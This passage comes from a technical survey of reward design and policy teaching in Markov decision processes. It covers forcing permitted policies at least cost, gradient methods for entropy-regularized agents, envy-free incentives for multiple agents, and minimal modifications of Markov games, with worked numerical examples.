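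The bound follows from modifying the best solution of the original problem. Given a policy that is optimal under that solution, lowering the reward of every other action by ε/μmin in each state the policy visits makes any policy that departs from it score at least ε lower. This extra change affects at most |S||A| rewards, which gives the square root in the bound.

The extra cost comes from separating policies that the designer considers equally acceptable. Suppose a single state has two permitted actions worth 1 each and a banned action worth 0, with a margin of 0.1. The original problem requires no change to the rewards. The surrogate requires a gap of 0.1 between the permitted actions, and the designer can create it at a cost of 0.071 by raising one by 0.05 and lowering the other by 0.05. The bound on the extra cost is 0.173. In the two-state example the bound is 2, but the extra cost is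 0 because the least-cost change already separates the two permitted policies.

The surrogate is still NP-hard in general, but for any fixed π the designer can use a convex program to find a change with nearly minimum cost. Since π may not visit every state, the designer uses the version described earlier, which treats the values of unvisited states as unknowns. The occupancy that converts a score margin into a Q-value margin can now depend on what the agent does in states that π never visits, so Banihashem and colleagues use its smallest possible value. This may make the margins wider than necessary, and Banihashem and colleagues bound the extra cost by the ℓ2 norm of the margins.

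### When actions do not affect what happens next

The problem becomes easy if the agent's actions don't affect the next state, as when a clerk decides how to serve each customer but not who comes next. Every policy then has the same occupancies μ(s), so the designer can treat each state separately.

In each state, the designer should favour the permitted action with the highest original reward, a\*. This gives the best performance, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that it also has the lowest cost. Suppose the designer has found the lowest-cost change that makes the agent choose a worse permitted action. If he swaps the new rewards of that action and a\*, the agent chooses a\* instead. The swap pairs the higher new reward with the higher original one, which never increases the sum of squared differences between new and original rewards. The same action is therefore best for both cost and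 performance, so λ has no effect on the solution.

The cheapest change has a simple form. The designer chooses a threshold x, lowers every other reward above x to x, and raises the reward of a\* to x + ε/μ(s). He leaves the remaining rewards alone. The threshold is the solution of

Σ max{0, R(s, a) − x} = x − R(s, a\*) + ε/μ(s), with the sum over all actions other than a\*.

The left side is the total amount by which he lowers rewards, and the right side is the amount by which he raises the reward of a\*. The two must be equal to minimize the ℓ2 cost.

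For example, suppose a state has one permitted action with a reward of 1 and two banned actions with rewards of 3 and 2, and ε/μ(s) is 0.1. The equation is then (3 − x) + (2 − x) = x − 0.9, so x is about 1.967.

| Action | Old reward | New reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 1 | 2.067 | +1.067 |
| Banned | 3 | 1.967 | −1.033 |
| Banned | 2 | 1.967 | −0.033 |

The ℓ2 cost is √(1.067² + 1.033² + 0.033²) ≈ 1.486. If the second banned action had a reward of 1.5, the threshold would be 1.95 and the designer would not change that reward.

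Adding a second permitted action with a reward of 0.5 does not change the solution, because 0.5 is below the threshold. If the designer required the new action instead, the threshold would be 1.8 and the cost would rise to 1.855.

### Two bounds for other environments

When actions do affect the next state, the cheapest permitted policy may perform badly and the best-performing one may be expensive. Banihashem and colleagues measure the total burden as

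Φ = cost of the change + λ · (score of the best unrestricted policy − score of the chosen policy),

where both scores use the original rewards and the chosen policy solves the surrogate problem. They bound Φ in terms of two gaps.

The performance gap Δρ is the score that the agent loses if it follows the best permitted policy instead of the best policy overall. It gives

(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · Δρ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μmin) · Δρ + (ε/μmin) · √(|S||A|).

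The Q-value gap ΔQ uses the Q-values of an agent that acts optimally under the original rewards. For each permitted policy, find the visited state where the policy's action falls furthest below the best action. ΔQ is the smallest such shortfall over all permitted policies. It gives

(λ · μmin + (1 − γ)/2) · ΔQ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|S|) · ΔQ + (ε/μmin) · √(|S||A|).

The lower bounds use a result by Ma and colleagues that closing a gap between optimal Q-values requires changing at least one reward by at least (1 − γ)/2 times the gap.

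For the upper bounds, the designer raises the reward of the chosen policy's action in each visited state by that action's shortfall, which is the same top-up that a paying designer uses to make an agent indifferent. The designer then lowers the rewards of the other actions in those states to create the margin. If no top-up exceeds ΔQ, the ℓ2 norm of the top-ups is at most √|S| · ΔQ. The average top-up, weighted by occupancy, equals the score that the agent loses, so the sum of the top-ups is at most that loss divided by μmin.

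In the two-state example with the ban on staying in A, Δρ is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. ΔQ, the loss from going to B, is 1.9. μmin is 0.1, because an agent that goes to B and stays there spends a tenth of its discounted time in A.

| λ | Actual Φ | Bounds from the performance gap | Bounds from the Q-value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.03 to 7.5 | 0.10 to 4.7 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.58 to 8.1 | 0.29 to 6.6 |
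| 10 | 5.98 | 5.53 to 13.0 | 2.00 to 23.7 |

The performance gap is more informative when λ is large, because the lost score then makes up most of Φ and λ has the same coefficient on both sides of the bound. The Q-value gap is more informative when λ is small, because ΔQ is never smaller than Δρ, so it gives the better lower bound at λ = 0, and its upper bound multiplies the gap by √|S| instead of 1/μmin.

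Both upper bounds include the margin term, which is 2 in the example and exceeds Φ at λ = 1. If some policy spends only a thousandth of its time in some state, a margin of 0.1 makes that term at least 100 · √(|S||A|). The upper bounds then give little information about the cost unless ε is very small.

When λ is 0, forcing the policy that attains ΔQ would cost at most 2√|S|/(1 − γ) times the minimum if there were no margin term. This is consistent with the hardness result, because ΔQ is zero in the covering puzzle and the entire cost comes from the margin.

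Banihashem and colleagues compute ΔQ with an algorithm called QGreedy:

1. For each state, find the permitted action with the smallest shortfall.
2. Record the largest of these shortfalls and the state where it occurs.
3. Remove that state, every action that might lead to it, and every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat until a starting state has gone. The smallest recorded shortfall is ΔQ.

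The policy that comes with this number can be a poor choice. In the two-state example, QGreedy has the agent go back and forth between A and B, because returning to A from B has no shortfall. A Q-value gap measures the loss from a single step if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Here that would mean staying in A after returning, which the ban forbids.

### The local search

The practical algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, starts from the best-performing permitted policy and looks for policies that are cheaper to force:

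1. Find the permitted policy with the highest original score and compute the cost of forcing it. This is the current policy.
2. List the states that the current policy visits, starting with the one where its action has the largest Q-value shortfall. These actions are likely to be the most expensive to force.
3. Take the next state on the list and temporarily ban the current policy's action there, on top of the bans already in force.
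4. Find the policy with the highest original score that obeys all the bans, and compute the cost of forcing it.
5. If its cost minus λ times its score is lower than the current policy's, make it the current policy, keep the new ban and return to step 2. Otherwise lift the temporary ban and return to step 3.
6. When no state on the list gives an improvement, return the current policy and the rewards that force it.

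In the two-state example with λ = 1, the search starts with the policy of going to B and staying there, which has an objective of 0.482 − 0.45 = 0.032. It can't ban going to B, because that would leave no permitted action in A. Banning staying in B would force the agent to go back and forth, which raises the objective to 0.923, so the search keeps the original policy.

The search always ends because every improvement permanently removes an action. It solves at most about |S|²|A| convex programs, or 1,600 for a grid with 20 states and four actions. The result is never worse than forcing the best-performing permitted policy, since the search starts there and accepts only improvements. But the search can miss the best solution because it picks each candidate by score and checks the cost only afterwards. It therefore never finds a low-cost policy that it could reach only through a higher-cost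 one.

### Three grid worlds

Banihashem and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small navigation tasks with a discount factor of 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In each task, an agent that reaches a goal collects a reward and returns to the start.

- **Cliff:** The goal gives 20 and every other action −1. The designer bans all moves onto cells at the edge of a cliff because he is unsure how safe they are.
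- **Action hacking:** Three goals, G1, G2 and G3, give 50, 10 and 5, and every other move gives −1. In the state next to the start, a move to the right takes the agent up instead with probability 0.2. The designer expects someone to tamper with the action that leads to G1, so he bans it.
- **Grass and mud:** Two goals give 50 each, four grass cells give 10, a mud cell gives −2, and all other actions give −1. The agent likes walking on the grass, which the designer wants to protect, so he bans moves onto it.

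They compared the search with three simpler methods that each force one particular policy. The numbers below are the cost minus the original score, so lower is better.

| Policy forced | Cliff | Action hacking | Grass and mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without bans | 0.27 | −2.04 | −9.54 |
| Best-performing permitted policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| QGreedy policy | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Constrain&Optimize | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

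The first row has the lowest numbers only because its policy breaks the bans in all three worlds. The agent already prefers this policy, so the designer changes rewards only to widen its margin. The row serves only as a reference point for how much the bans add to the cost.

In the cliff world, the search keeps the best-performing permitted policy, which takes the agent on a longer path away from the edge. Under the QGreedy policy, the agent moves back and forth between the start and the cell below it and never reaches the goal. In the action-hacking world, the search sends the agent to G3, although G2 has a higher reward. Banihashem and colleagues explain that the designer then mainly has to make up the difference in reward between G3 and G2, since the agent could reach G1 only 20% of the time from the start. In the grass world, the best-performing permitted policy takes a detour to the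 same goal as before, while the search sends the agent to the other goal, which yields less total reward but requires smaller changes to the rewards.

Further experiments varied the margin ε from 0 to 1 and λ from 0 to 10. The search did consistently better than both methods that respect the bans. The two methods that force high-scoring policies gained the most from a higher λ, and a larger margin hurt them more than it hurt the search and QGreedy.

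The search cannot do worse than the best-performing permitted policy, so the comparison with QGreedy is more meaningful. Banihashem and colleagues do not report the true optimum, so neither comparison shows how far the results are from it. Three hand-made grids are also too few to show how often the search gets stuck.

### Bans when the size of the change does not matter

If the size of the reward change did not matter, the designer could lower the rewards of all banned actions until no near-optimal policy uses them. The other rewards would stay the same, so the agent would still seek the highest original score among permitted policies.

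Research on safe reinforcement learning usually takes this approach. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show that there is always a finite penalty for failures that makes the optimal behaviour safe, and that a larger penalty does not harm optimality. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. That penalty is close to what a designer trying to change rewards at least cost would want to know.

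*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty for a simple case, in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. If an unsafe action leads there within H steps, ordinary rewards lie between rmin and rmax, and the discount factor is γ, the unsafe action earns at most [(1 − γ^H) · rmax − γ^H · C]/(1 − γ). The agent can earn at least rmin/(1 − γ) by staying safe, so C is large enough if it exceeds (rmax − rmin)/γ^H − rmax. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10, this threshold is about 1.87.

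A penalty on its own can also make an agent useless. *RLVP* (2026) penalises bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, and describes an "inaction trap" in which an agent trained only on the penalty avoids the penalty by achieving nothing. The QGreedy policy in the cliff world similarly obeys every ban but never reaches the goal. *RLVP* recommends keeping the reward for completing the task and adding a credit for the correct alternative to each bad action. In admissible policy teaching, the term with λ gives the designer a reason to avoid such policies.

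Constrain&Optimize works only for worlds small enough to list every state and action, and Banihashem and colleagues leave an extension to larger ones as future work. As of 2026, nobody seems to have extended it directly. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues go beyond the tabular setting and study linear MDPs, whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but they prescribe a single target policy. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates a penalty for unsafe states while it learns. The experiments include a standard policy-gradient method as well as Q-learning on a small grid, so the approach is not limited to tabular methods. It aims for a safe policy but does not try to minimize the change to the rewards.

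## Agents that choose probabilistically, and gradient methods for large problems

Methods for problems too large to list state by state usually assume that the agent takes better actions more often, but not always. Its behaviour then changes a little with every change in the rewards, so a designer can improve the rewards in small steps. This doesn't work with an agent that always takes the best action, because a small change either leaves its behaviour the same or switches it completely.

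The standard model pays the agent for being unpredictable. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of R(s, a) + τ · H(s), where H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its choice in state s. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The temperature τ > 0 sets how much the agent values it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the solution as

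Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), and π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ),

with the sum over actions. The values now include future entropy bonuses. How much more often the agent takes one action than another depends only on the difference between their Q-values. At τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.22 makes one action nine times as likely as the other. As τ goes to zero, the agent becomes the perfect optimiser of the earlier sections.

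The designer no longer needs a margin to rule out ties, because this agent has only one optimal policy. But the scale of the rewards now matters. Multiplying them all by ten makes the agent much less random unless its temperature also rises tenfold.

### The rewards that induce a stochastic target

Let the target π† give every action a positive probability. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π gives τ log π†(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and solving for the reward gives

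R(s, a) = τ log π†(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

Any reward that induces π† therefore has this form. Cao and colleagues also prove that every reward of this form induces π†, whatever function V the designer picks. If V gives the value of the next state, then under this reward Q(s, a) equals τ log π†(a | s) + V(s). The sum of exp(Q(s, a)/τ) over actions is then exp(V(s)/τ), because the probabilities add up to 1. This means V satisfies the equation that defines the agent's value function. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V is the agent's value function and π† is its policy.

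The terms containing V form a shaping reward with potential −V. With a perfect optimiser, the designer had much more freedom, because he could also widen any gap without changing the agent's behaviour. Here each gap must have one exact size, so he can vary the reward only along the |S| shaping directions.

Finding the cheapest suitable reward is now easy under the ℓ2 norm. The designer minimises

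Σ [τ log π†(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − R(s, a)]²

over V, where R is the original reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with |S| unknowns and no inequalities. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, solve a version in which the original reward is zero and each square counts in proportion to how often an expert takes that action. They use it to single out one of the many rewards that explain the expert's behaviour.

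Their results also apply to a designer who has only recordings of the behaviour he wants. He has to estimate π† from them first, and the least-squares step does not magnify the error in his estimate. The squared error in the reward falls roughly as N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where N is the number of observations, d is the number of state dimensions, and β measures how smooth the Q-values are. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 3 times as much data in two dimensions and 64 times as much in twenty.

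In principle, the designer does not need to know the agent's original rewards. If he observes its current policy π₀, the formula gives him those rewards up to a shaping term, and the least-squares problem already allows any shaping term. He only has to find the smallest change of the form τ log(π†(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) plus shaping. This replaces the rounds of offers and guesses that Zhang and Parkes needed, but it requires good estimates of rare choices, which can take a very long time to observe. At τ = 0.1, the agent in the two-state example goes from A to B about six times in a billion.

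### The example at a temperature of 0.1

Suppose that the designer wants the agent to go from A with probability 0.9 and to stay in B with probability 0.9. Since 0.1 · log 0.9 ≈ −0.011 and 0.1 · log 0.1 ≈ −0.230, the suitable rewards are

- A, stay: −0.230 + 0.1 · V(A)
- A, go: −0.011 + V(A) − 0.9 · V(B)
- B, stay: −0.011 + 0.1 · V(B)
- B, back: −0.230 + V(B) − 0.9 · V(A)

The least-squares solution is V(A) ≈ 4.906 and V(B) ≈ 5.002.

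| State | Action | Old reward | New reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 0.260 | −0.740 |
| A | go | 0 | 0.394 | +0.394 |
| B | stay | 0.5 | 0.490 | −0.010 |
| B | back | 0 | 0.356 | +0.356 |

The ℓ2 cost is 0.911, nearly twice the 0.482 needed to make a perfect optimiser go to B and stay there. The perfect optimiser only had to rank the actions correctly, by at least the margin, but this agent has to take them with exactly the right probabilities, which requires a gap of 0.1 · log 9 ≈ 0.22 in both states. Under the original rewards, the gaps for an agent that follows the target, including its one-in-ten departures, are −0.685 in A and 0.815 in B. The designer has to raise the gap in A by about 0.90 and also lower the gap in B by about 0.60, although a wide gap in B did no harm before. To lower it, he raises the reward for going back, an action he wants only a tenth of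 the time. He also can't use his most useful change, raising the reward for staying in B, because it would increase both gaps.

If he accepted probabilities of at least 0.9, the cost would fall to about 0.58, and the agent would almost never leave B. So about 0.10 of the extra cost comes from needing a wider gap in A than the earlier margin of 0.1, and 0.33 comes from matching the probabilities exactly. Lowering the temperature τ towards zero only reduces the cost to 0.83, because an almost perfect optimiser mixes its actions only if it is almost indifferent between them. No finite reward makes this agent choose an action with certainty.

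The designer also has to know the agent's temperature τ. With the rewards in the table, an agent would take each target action 75% of the time if τ = 0.2 and 98.8% of the time if τ = 0.05.

### Differentiating the agent's response

In a large problem, the designer describes the rewards with a list of adjustable numbers x, such as tax rates or the weights of a neural network, instead of setting each reward separately. He wants to minimise an objective F(x) that depends on x and on the policy the agent adopts in response. He can do this by gradient descent if he knows the derivative of F with respect to x, including the effect of x on the agent's policy. This derivative is called the hypergradient.

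The gradient of the agent's policy with respect to the rewards is useless if the agent is a perfect optimiser, because its policy changes only in sudden jumps. *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adds entropy to the agent's objective, which removes the ties and jumps. The designer predicts the agent's reaction, updates the rewards or transitions, and repeats. In the example at τ = 0.1, lowering the reward for staying from 0.46 to 0.44 raises the agent's probability of going, on each visit to A, from 11% to 22%, whereas a perfect optimiser would switch from never going to always going.

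The general way to compute a hypergradient uses the implicit function theorem. Let θ be the parameters of the agent's policy and J(θ, x) its return. At the agent's optimum θ\*, the derivative of J with respect to θ is zero. When the designer changes x slightly, θ\* has to move so that the derivative stays zero, which gives

dθ\*/dx = −[∂²J/∂θ²]⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂θ∂x.

The matrix in brackets, the Hessian, has one row and one column for each policy parameter. For a policy with a million parameters, the designer would have to compute and invert a matrix with a trillion entries. *PARL* (2023), a framework for aligning policies with human feedback, uses this method and converges at a rate of O(1/T) after T updates. But Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, argue that the Hessian prevents it from scaling to large policies.

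The formula for the probabilistic agent offers a shortcut. Differentiating it gives

dπ(a | s)/dx = (1/τ) · π(a | s) · (dQ(s, a)/dx − dV(s)/dx).

Since the agent's policy is already optimal, small changes in it do not affect the agent's values to first order. So dQ/dx is the expected discounted sum of the reward's derivatives along the agent's path, and the designer can estimate it by watching the agent.

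In the example, let x be the reward for staying in A, currently 0.45. The agent goes with probability 0.165. The expected discounted number of times it collects the staying reward is 3.37 if it follows its policy from A, and 0.01 if it goes at once. The derivative of the probability of going with respect to x is therefore 10 · 0.165 · (0.01 − 3.37) ≈ −5.5. Cutting the reward by 0.01 raises that probability by about 5.5 percentage points, which agrees with the figures for 0.44 and 0.46.

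But a smooth objective can still have a gradient too small to be useful. At the original reward of 1, the same cut raises the probability of going by about one in a billion, so gradient descent would hardly move. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a high temperature, which smooths the problem, and lowering it during the search to make the objective more accurate. That works if the designer predicts the agent's reaction with a model, because he can set the model's temperature but not a real agent's.

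### Replacing the agent's problem with a penalty

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid differentiating the agent's solution. In a penalty method, the designer searches over rewards and policies together and adds a charge for any policy that the agent would not choose:

minimise f(x, π) + (1/σ) · [the agent's highest possible return under x − its return from π].

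Here f is the designer's objective. If σ is small, the designer gains little by assuming a policy far from the agent's best, and solving the problem requires only first derivatives. But for any positive σ, the solution may be based on a policy that is only close to the agent's best.

Saxena and colleagues explain how much data this needs. With a batch of B samples, the squared error of the gradient is about σ² from the penalty plus 1/(σ²B) from sampling, so changing σ to reduce one part increases the other. With the best σ, the squared error is about 1/√B. Reducing it to ε therefore takes about 1/ε² samples per update, and with about 1/ε updates the total is 1/ε³. Their method instead uses the formula for the probabilistic agent, which removes the trade-off and lowers the total to about 1/ε². Reducing the error tenfold then takes 100 times as many samples instead of 1,000 times as many. The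 formula is exact only if the agent's policy network can represent the ideal probabilities. Otherwise, some error remains however many samples are used.

Other recent work reduces the computation needed to retrain the agent after every change. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a penalty with a single loop that updates the rewards and the policy together. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) note that an agent with constraints of its own, such as a spending limit, can have several best policies, which may change abruptly with x, so the usual hypergradients do not apply. They evaluate the designer's choice of x by the average result of the particular algorithm that trains the agent, which is well defined even when the best policy is not unique or changes abruptly.

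### An algorithm that only watches the agent

Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, use the shortcut formula in an algorithm called Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD). It allows for many agents with different preferences, or one agent in varying circumstances, and the designer does not need to know how they learn. Each round works as follows:

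1. Draw an agent or a task at random, and let the agent train under the current rewards until its policy is nearly optimal.
2. Draw a state s at random, with probability ν(s), and an action a from the agent's policy.
3. Watch the agent act for a random number of steps and add up the reward derivatives, to estimate how x affects the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s). The random stopping time takes the place of discounting.
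4. Multiply this estimate by the derivative of the designer's objective with respect to π(a | s), divide by τ · ν(s), and add the direct effect of x on the objective.
5. Move x a small step α against the result.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns one of the values of x it has tried, picked at random. Thoma and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient at that value is at most of order 1/(αT) + δ + α, where δ measures how far the agents' policies are from optimal. The first term comes from stopping after a limited number of rounds, the second from the bias that imperfect agents introduce, and the third from sampling noise. If α and δ shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so does the whole bound, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

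A small gradient only means that no small change in x would help much. The designer may still be far from the best rewards, so the guarantee does not conflict with the hardness results for budgets and permitted sets.

Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD in a grid of four rooms, where an agent walks to one of two goals. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise at random. The designer wants the agent to pass through a marked cell and can attach penalties of up to 0.2 to its moves, but the penalties used count against the designer's objective. Small penalties are enough when the agent is heading for one of the goals, because the shortest path there already leads through the room with the marked cell. To divert the agent on its way to the other goal, the designer has to block the shorter route entirely. Using few penalties and leaving that route open is a local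 optimum.

Thoma and colleagues compared HPGD with the method of Chen and colleagues, which computes exact gradients from full knowledge of the agent's problem, and with a method that estimates gradients only from changes in the objective. With a temperature of 0.001 and the lowest price for penalties, HPGD averaged 0.91 over ten runs, and the other two averaged 0.58 and 0.59. HPGD escaped the local optimum after about 5,000 steps and used the whole penalty allowance, while the others used 38% and 26% of it. Thoma and colleagues attribute this escape to noise in HPGD's gradient estimates.

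However, they chose that setting to show this effect. Across the nine combinations of temperature and price, HPGD was clearly ahead in two, and the exact-gradient method scored higher than HPGD in five, by 0.03 to 0.12. The more useful result is that HPGD, using only observations of the agent's behaviour, came close to a method that uses full knowledge of the agent's problem.

In a second test, the designer set income and sales taxes for two groups of simulated households that learned how much to work and consume. HPGD raised social welfare by about 25% and converged faster than the method without gradients. It also set a low tax on the good that households liked most and a high tax on the one they liked least, which the other method did not do. Both tests used simulated agents that retrained after every change, which would be impractical with real households because it would take thousands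 of tax reforms.

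## Steering several agents at once

Designers often have to steer several agents, such as the students in a class or the firms that use the same network. If each agent acts in its own copy of the environment, the designer can write the earlier inequalities once per agent. The agents may still have to share one set of incentives or compare the incentives they receive. If the agents affect one another, each agent's best action depends on what it expects the others to do, and the target has to be an equilibrium of a game.

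### One set of incentives for everyone

*Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) is an early attempt at the first case. It extends Zhang and Parkes's framework to agents that do not interact but all receive the same incentives. In its example, a website developer wants visitors with different interests to view certain pages in a certain order.

The agents share the transitions and the discount factor and differ only in their rewards. For a given state and unwanted action, their inequalities therefore have the same coefficients and differ only in how much incentive they require. The designer can keep only the inequality that requires the most incentive, so the linear program does not grow with the number of agents.

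Suppose that a second agent joins the two-state example and that its reward for staying in A is 0.8 instead of 1. With a margin of 0.1 in Q-values, the designer could get the first agent to adopt the target policy for a total payment of 6.5 and the second for 4.5. If the designer must offer both agents the same payment, it has to be the 0.722 per step in B that the first agent requires, and the total for the two agents rises from 11 to 13.

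If the designer can spend at most 5 on each agent, no shared incentive works for both. Dufton and Larson look for the largest group that can be taught with one incentive function by testing subsets from the largest down, but 20 agents have over a million subsets. The designer can also accept behaviour similar to the target policy, measured for instance by how much time each agent spends in each state in the long run, and search for good incentives by trial and error. Dufton and Larson mainly measured speed in their tests on small grids. They set the budget high enough to teach every agent, so the results don't show how often one incentive function is enough.

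### Personal incentives and envy

A designer who tailors the incentives pays less, but the agents may resent the differences. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, study a teacher who gives language students extra credit for working on their weakest skills. The students have different interests and may also have different discount factors. Gan and colleagues define three levels of fairness:

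- **Weak envy-freeness:** no agent would gain from another agent's reward changes if it kept following the target policy.
- **Envy-freeness:** no agent would gain from another's reward changes even if it could then choose any policy.
- **Strong envy-freeness:** all agents get the same reward changes.

The separate payments in the example fail even the weakest condition, since the second agent would rather receive the first agent's 6.5 than its own 4.5. The designer could instead fine the first agent 0.65 and the second 0.45 for staying in A. Neither agent is fined while it follows the target policy, so the scheme is weakly envy-free. But it isn't envy-free, because the first agent could stay in A under the second agent's smaller fine and earn 5.5, more than the 4.5 it earns from the target policy.

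| Condition | Fine for the first agent | Fine for the second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or weak envy-freeness | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Envy-freeness | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Strong envy-freeness | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.3 |

Envy-freeness also helps a designer who cannot tell the agents apart. The designer can let each agent pick a scheme from the list, and no agent gains by claiming to be another.

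If the designer may use penalties, a strongly envy-free scheme always exists. When all rewards lie between −h and h, the designer can penalize every unwanted action by 2h/(1 − γ) + ε, where γ is the highest discount factor among the agents. Later rewards cannot make up for a penalty this large.

With bonuses alone, even a weakly envy-free scheme may not exist. Gan and colleagues prove this with two agents that have the same rewards but different discount factors, 0.9 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. Each agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The wanted action keeps the agent in the first state but ends the process in the second. In either state, the unwanted action earns 1 and leads to the other state. For the wanted action, the designer offers agent i a bonus of xᵢ per step in the first state and a single bonus of yᵢ in the second. The repeated bonus is worth 10x₁ to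 agent 1, so agent 1 ends the process from the second state only if y₁ > 1 + 9x₁. Agent 2 stays in the first state only if 2x₂ > 1 + 0.5y₂, which means y₂ < 4x₂ − 2.

If neither envies the other, then 10x₁ + y₁ ≥ 10x₂ + y₂ and 2x₂ + y₂ ≥ 2x₁ + y₁. Together these give x₁ ≥ x₂ and y₂ ≥ y₁. Therefore

9x₁ + 1 < y₁ ≤ y₂ < 4x₂ − 2 ≤ 4x₁ − 2,

which requires a negative x₁. When all agents have the same discount factor, this conflict disappears, and a bonus-only scheme that treats everyone identically always exists.

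### The price of fairness

Finding the least-cost fair scheme is still a convex problem. The designer adds variables for the value each agent would get under every other agent's scheme, and requires each agent's own scheme to be worth at least as much to it. These constraints are linear. Gan and colleagues minimise the sum of the agents' ℓ2 costs, but minimising total payments under the same constraints gives a linear program.

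The price of fairness is the cost of the cheapest fair scheme divided by the cost of the cheapest scheme without a fairness condition, in the worst case. Let n be the number of agents, m the number of state-action pairs, and λ the largest value of 1/(1 − γ) among the agents. Up to constant factors, the price grows as follows:

| Allowed changes | Weak envy-freeness | Envy-freeness or strong envy-freeness |
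|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and penalties | λ√m | λn√m |
| Bonuses only, with equal discount factors | λn√m | λ²n√m |

Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 thus multiplies the worst-case price by 10, or by 100 in the lower right cell.

The top-left bound comes from fining each of agent i's unwanted actions 2Cᵢ/(1 − γᵢ), where Cᵢ is the cost of teaching that agent alone. This changes at most m rewards, so it costs at most 2λ√m · Cᵢ. No agent envies another because none of them pays a fine.

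The number of agents matters under the stricter conditions. For example, one agent may need a bonus of 1 in a single state while the others already follow the target policy. If the others receive the same bonus, they start to make detours to collect it, and the designer then has to change the rewards for every agent in every state where such a detour begins.

These are worst cases, and Gan and colleagues ran no experiments on typical ones. In the two-state example, treating both agents identically costs only 18% more than treating them separately, under any of the three norms. The paper's conditions concern only the added rewards, so a scheme can be envy-free even if one agent ends up much better off overall.

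### Promises that never fall due

When agents interact, a designer may be able to change their behaviour without paying anything. Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two agents who each choose a fast or a slow service provider. If both choose the same one, its speed halves. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second agent: fast | Second agent: slow |
|---|---|---|
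| **First agent: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **First agent: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which the agents choose different providers. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its action alone. Suppose the designer wants the first agent to choose the fast provider and the second to choose the slow one. The designer promises the first agent 10 if both choose fast, and the second agent 10 if both choose slow. If the second agent chooses fast, the first now gets 13 from fast and 4 from slow. If the second chooses slow, the first gets 6 from fast and 2 from slow. Fast is therefore the first agent's dominant action, meaning that it is best whatever the other agent does. Slow is likewise dominant for the second agent. The agents then choose different providers, so the designer pays neither of the promised rewards.

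Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the price of making any target z dominant is

k(z) = Σ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

with the sum over agents and the maximum over agent i's actions xᵢ. Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, and z₋ᵢ are the other agents' target actions. The price is therefore what each agent gives up by complying when the others also comply. It is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium. If the designer wanted both agents on the fast provider, each would give up 1, so he would have to pay 2.

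Free promises of this kind need at least two agents, because the designer pays an agent for taking its target action only if another agent departs from the target. The designer must be able to see what the agents do, and the agents must believe the designer would pay.

The scheme can fail when an agent has private information. In one example, an agent should take a different action depending on a signal that the designer cannot see. After one signal, the promise for the first action has to be at least 7 higher than the promise for the second, and after the other signal it has to be at least 1 lower, so no pair of promises works for both.

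Accepting a set of outcomes instead of a single one again makes the problem NP-hard. According to *Game Implementation* (2022), nobody has published a proof that the problem is in NP, because the promises might need too many digits to write down.

### Modifying a Markov game

A Markov game extends an MDP to several agents, whose joint action determines the rewards and the next state. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) covers two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, with a fixed number of steps H. The designer wants a particular pair of policies to be the only equilibrium in every state at every step, including states the players never reach. The policies may be mixed, meaning that a player chooses among several actions at random. The designer can also require the game's value, the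 first player's expected total payoff, to lie in a chosen range.

For a mixed policy to be part of the only equilibrium, three conditions must hold in every state and at every step:

1. Each action that a player uses must have the same Q-value against the other's target policy.
2. Each unused action must be strictly worse.
3. A matrix built from the Q-values of the used actions must be invertible.

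The third condition rules out other mixes that would satisfy the first. If every payoff were zero, for example, both players would be indifferent and any pair of policies would be an equilibrium.

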